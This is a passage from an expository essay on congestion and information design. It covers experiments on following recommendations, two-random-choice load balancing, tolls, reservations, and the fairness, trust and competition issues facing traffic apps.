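Participants followed 75% of the recommendations, but they overused box B in the bad state. Most people who were recommended B chose it, as they should have. The excess came from the other three people in the group, who chose B 29% of the time in that state.

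Lu argues that these people were gambling that others would obey. If the state was bad and everyone else obeyed, only two people would be in box B, and a third would earn 15 points there instead of 10. Use of box B in the bad state also rose over the ten rounds, which Lu takes as a sign that people learned to gamble, but the evidence for a trend is weak because there were only three sessions of this kind.

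Choosing B after a recommendation of A was a poor gamble. If everyone else followed their recommendations, a participant who was recommended A could expect 22.5 points from choosing A and 21.25 from choosing B. Given how often others actually chose B, its expected payoff was only about 18. Some of these choices may therefore have been mistakes or habit rather than strategy. Participants had chosen B about 37% of the time before the recommendations began, and afterwards they knew only that a recommendation of A made the good state more likely, not by how much.

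The tax reduced use of B in both states, but in the bad state it pushed use below two people, the best number for the group. Lu argues that one person is a fairer target, because a fixed tax is the same in both states. If the same number of people must choose B in both states, the group's average total is highest with one person, at 105 points. It could reach 110 if the number could vary by state.

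Lu reports that the group's average total fell from 92.8 to 87.3 points with recommendations and rose from 93.0 to 95.7 with the tax. These totals don't fit the payoffs. If the two states are weighted equally, the reported averages and standard deviations of use imply that the total rose from about 95 to 101 points with recommendations and, if the tax itself isn't counted as a loss, from about 96 to 101 with the tax. The recommendations caused overuse in the bad state, but they kept more people out of box B in the good state, where crowding lowered the group's total more.

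The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the state before they chose. They probably didn't, since they used box B equally often in both states during the first ten rounds. If they did see it, they learned nothing new about box A from the recommendations.

Forges and Ray describe an experiment by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich in which people followed about 75% of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't. In another experiment, people were less likely to follow recommendations that gave the two players more unequal payoffs. A provider should therefore expect some people to disobey even when its advice is sound.

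### The better of two random options

A similar problem occurs when computer systems distribute jobs among servers. Sending each job to the server with the shortest queue works well if the reported queue lengths are current. But if the system updates them only at intervals, every job that arrives between two updates goes to the same server.

The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher studied this problem in the 1990s and found that it can be much better for each job to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter reported queue. The second premise then no longer holds, because different jobs compare different pairs.

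Suppose there are ten servers, each of which can finish ten jobs between updates, and 90 jobs arrive in that time. If all of them go to the server that looked emptiest, it ends up with 80 more jobs than before, while the others run out of work. With $n$ servers and two random picks, the server with the $k$th shortest reported queue gets a share of

$$\frac{2(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

of the jobs. The emptiest of the ten therefore gets 20%, or 18 jobs, and the busiest gets none. The emptiest server's queue grows by only eight, and the busiest one has time to catch up.

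When the figures are very old, even this sends too many jobs to the emptiest server. If the system updated the figures a tenth as often, that server would receive 180 jobs between updates and finish 100, so its queue would grow by 80. Assigning each job to a random server would then work better than using the figures.

An app could use the same method for charging points by showing each driver two nearby stations picked at random. The method wouldn't help with a choice between two roads, since all drivers would be comparing the same pair. Drivers may also dislike seeing only part of the map, and those who find the other stations elsewhere can all head for the emptiest one again.

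### Tolls and reservations

A toll can correct a slow equilibrium that recommendations can't. On Pigou's roads, a toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of drivers' time moves half the drivers to the wide road and cuts the average trip from 60 minutes to 45.

But the drivers don't gain unless they get the money back. Those on the wide road still spend 60 minutes, and those on the narrow road spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30. If the operator divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each receives the equivalent of 15 minutes. Lu cites research showing that people may reject an efficient tax when they don't understand its purpose or can't see where the revenue goes.

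A toll acts on the fifth premise by making fewer people want to respond, but a fixed toll doesn't stop the rest from moving together. If two identical roads have the same toll, drivers who all see that one was empty yesterday will still rush to it. To prevent this, the toll would have to rise as drivers arrive, and they would have to see the current toll before choosing a road. Lu also mentions an experiment by Jason Delaney and Sarah Jacobson in which payments and information together reduced overuse more than either did alone.

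Reservations remove the third premise, that people act before they see what others do. Once drivers have booked all ten sockets at a charging station, an eleventh driver can see it is full and go elsewhere. The operator must be able to turn away people without a booking, and sockets stand idle when people book and don't come. Booking also favours people who can plan ahead.

A booking system can also ask people to commit before they know which option they will get. *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection* (2020) gives an example in which recommendations do no better than full information if drivers can see them before deciding whether to follow them. If drivers must accept or decline before seeing their recommendations, they all accept, and the total cost is the lowest possible.

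But people may be reluctant to make such a commitment. Forges and Ray describe an experiment in which fewer than 10% of pairs agreed to let a mediator choose for both players, although about 70% of participants accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when nobody else was involved.

Voluntary commitment wouldn't solve Pigou's problem either. A driver who agreed to be assigned at random to one of the two roads could expect a 45-minute trip, but one who declined could take the half-empty narrow road in 30 minutes.

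### Fairness, trust and competition

Private messages treat people differently. In the roadworks example, a sixth of the drivers need 44 minutes on a bad day and the rest need 56. Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy fair if everyone making the same trip has the same chance of getting each message, whatever the conditions. The roadworks policy is fair in this sense, since each driver gets the side road on one bad day in six on average. It also leaves nobody worse off than full information would, because with full information everyone would need 56 minutes on a bad day. Das and colleagues point out, however, that in their version of Braess's network some drivers have longer trips on some days than they would with full information.

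Trust is a harder problem. On days with roadworks, the app sends five-sixths of the drivers to a road that takes 12 minutes longer than the alternative. This doesn't deceive drivers who know the rule, and following the app's advice is in their interest on average. But a driver who gets stuck in the roadworks and later learns that the app had information about them may still feel deceived.

A provider may even have a reason to exaggerate. Brown (2022), in *Providing Slowdown Information to Improve Selfish Routing*, considers drivers who dislike being slowed down, apart from the time they lose. The provider tells them how much longer each road takes than it would if it were empty. Drivers then judge a road as if its travel time were

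$$\text{actual time} - \gamma\beta \times \text{time when empty},$$

where $\beta$ is their dislike of slowdowns and $\gamma$ is the strength of the message, with $\gamma = 1$ for an accurate one.

On Pigou's roads, the wide road never slows down, so the message makes it more attractive. If $\beta$ is 1/4 for everyone, accurate information moves a quarter of the drivers to it, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 49. Doubling the reported slowdowns moves half the drivers and lowers the average to 45. The model leaves out the possibility that drivers who discover the exaggeration will stop believing the reports. Brown also proves that on some networks, slowdown information of any strength can make trips longer.

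Most of this theory assumes that the provider wants to minimise total travel time. Koessler and colleagues' methods work for any goal, so a company could also use them to send drivers where it earns the most.

Competition makes it hard to withhold information, even when withholding it benefits everyone. Suppose all drivers follow the roadworks recommendations and average 37 minutes. A rival app then offers full information. The first driver to switch takes the highway on normal days and the side road on bad ones, and averages 32 minutes. Others follow, the side road fills up, and once everyone has switched, the average is 38 minutes.

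Das and colleagues suggest that a stable group of firms might avoid this outcome if each expected the others to retaliate. They add that traffic apps need many users to collect good data, which makes it hard for new rivals to enter the market. Drivers can also undermine the system without changing apps, by checking several phones in the same car. If any phone recommends the side road, the driver knows about the roadworks. Das and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because most people drive alone and an app could use GPS to send the same message to every phone in a vehicle.
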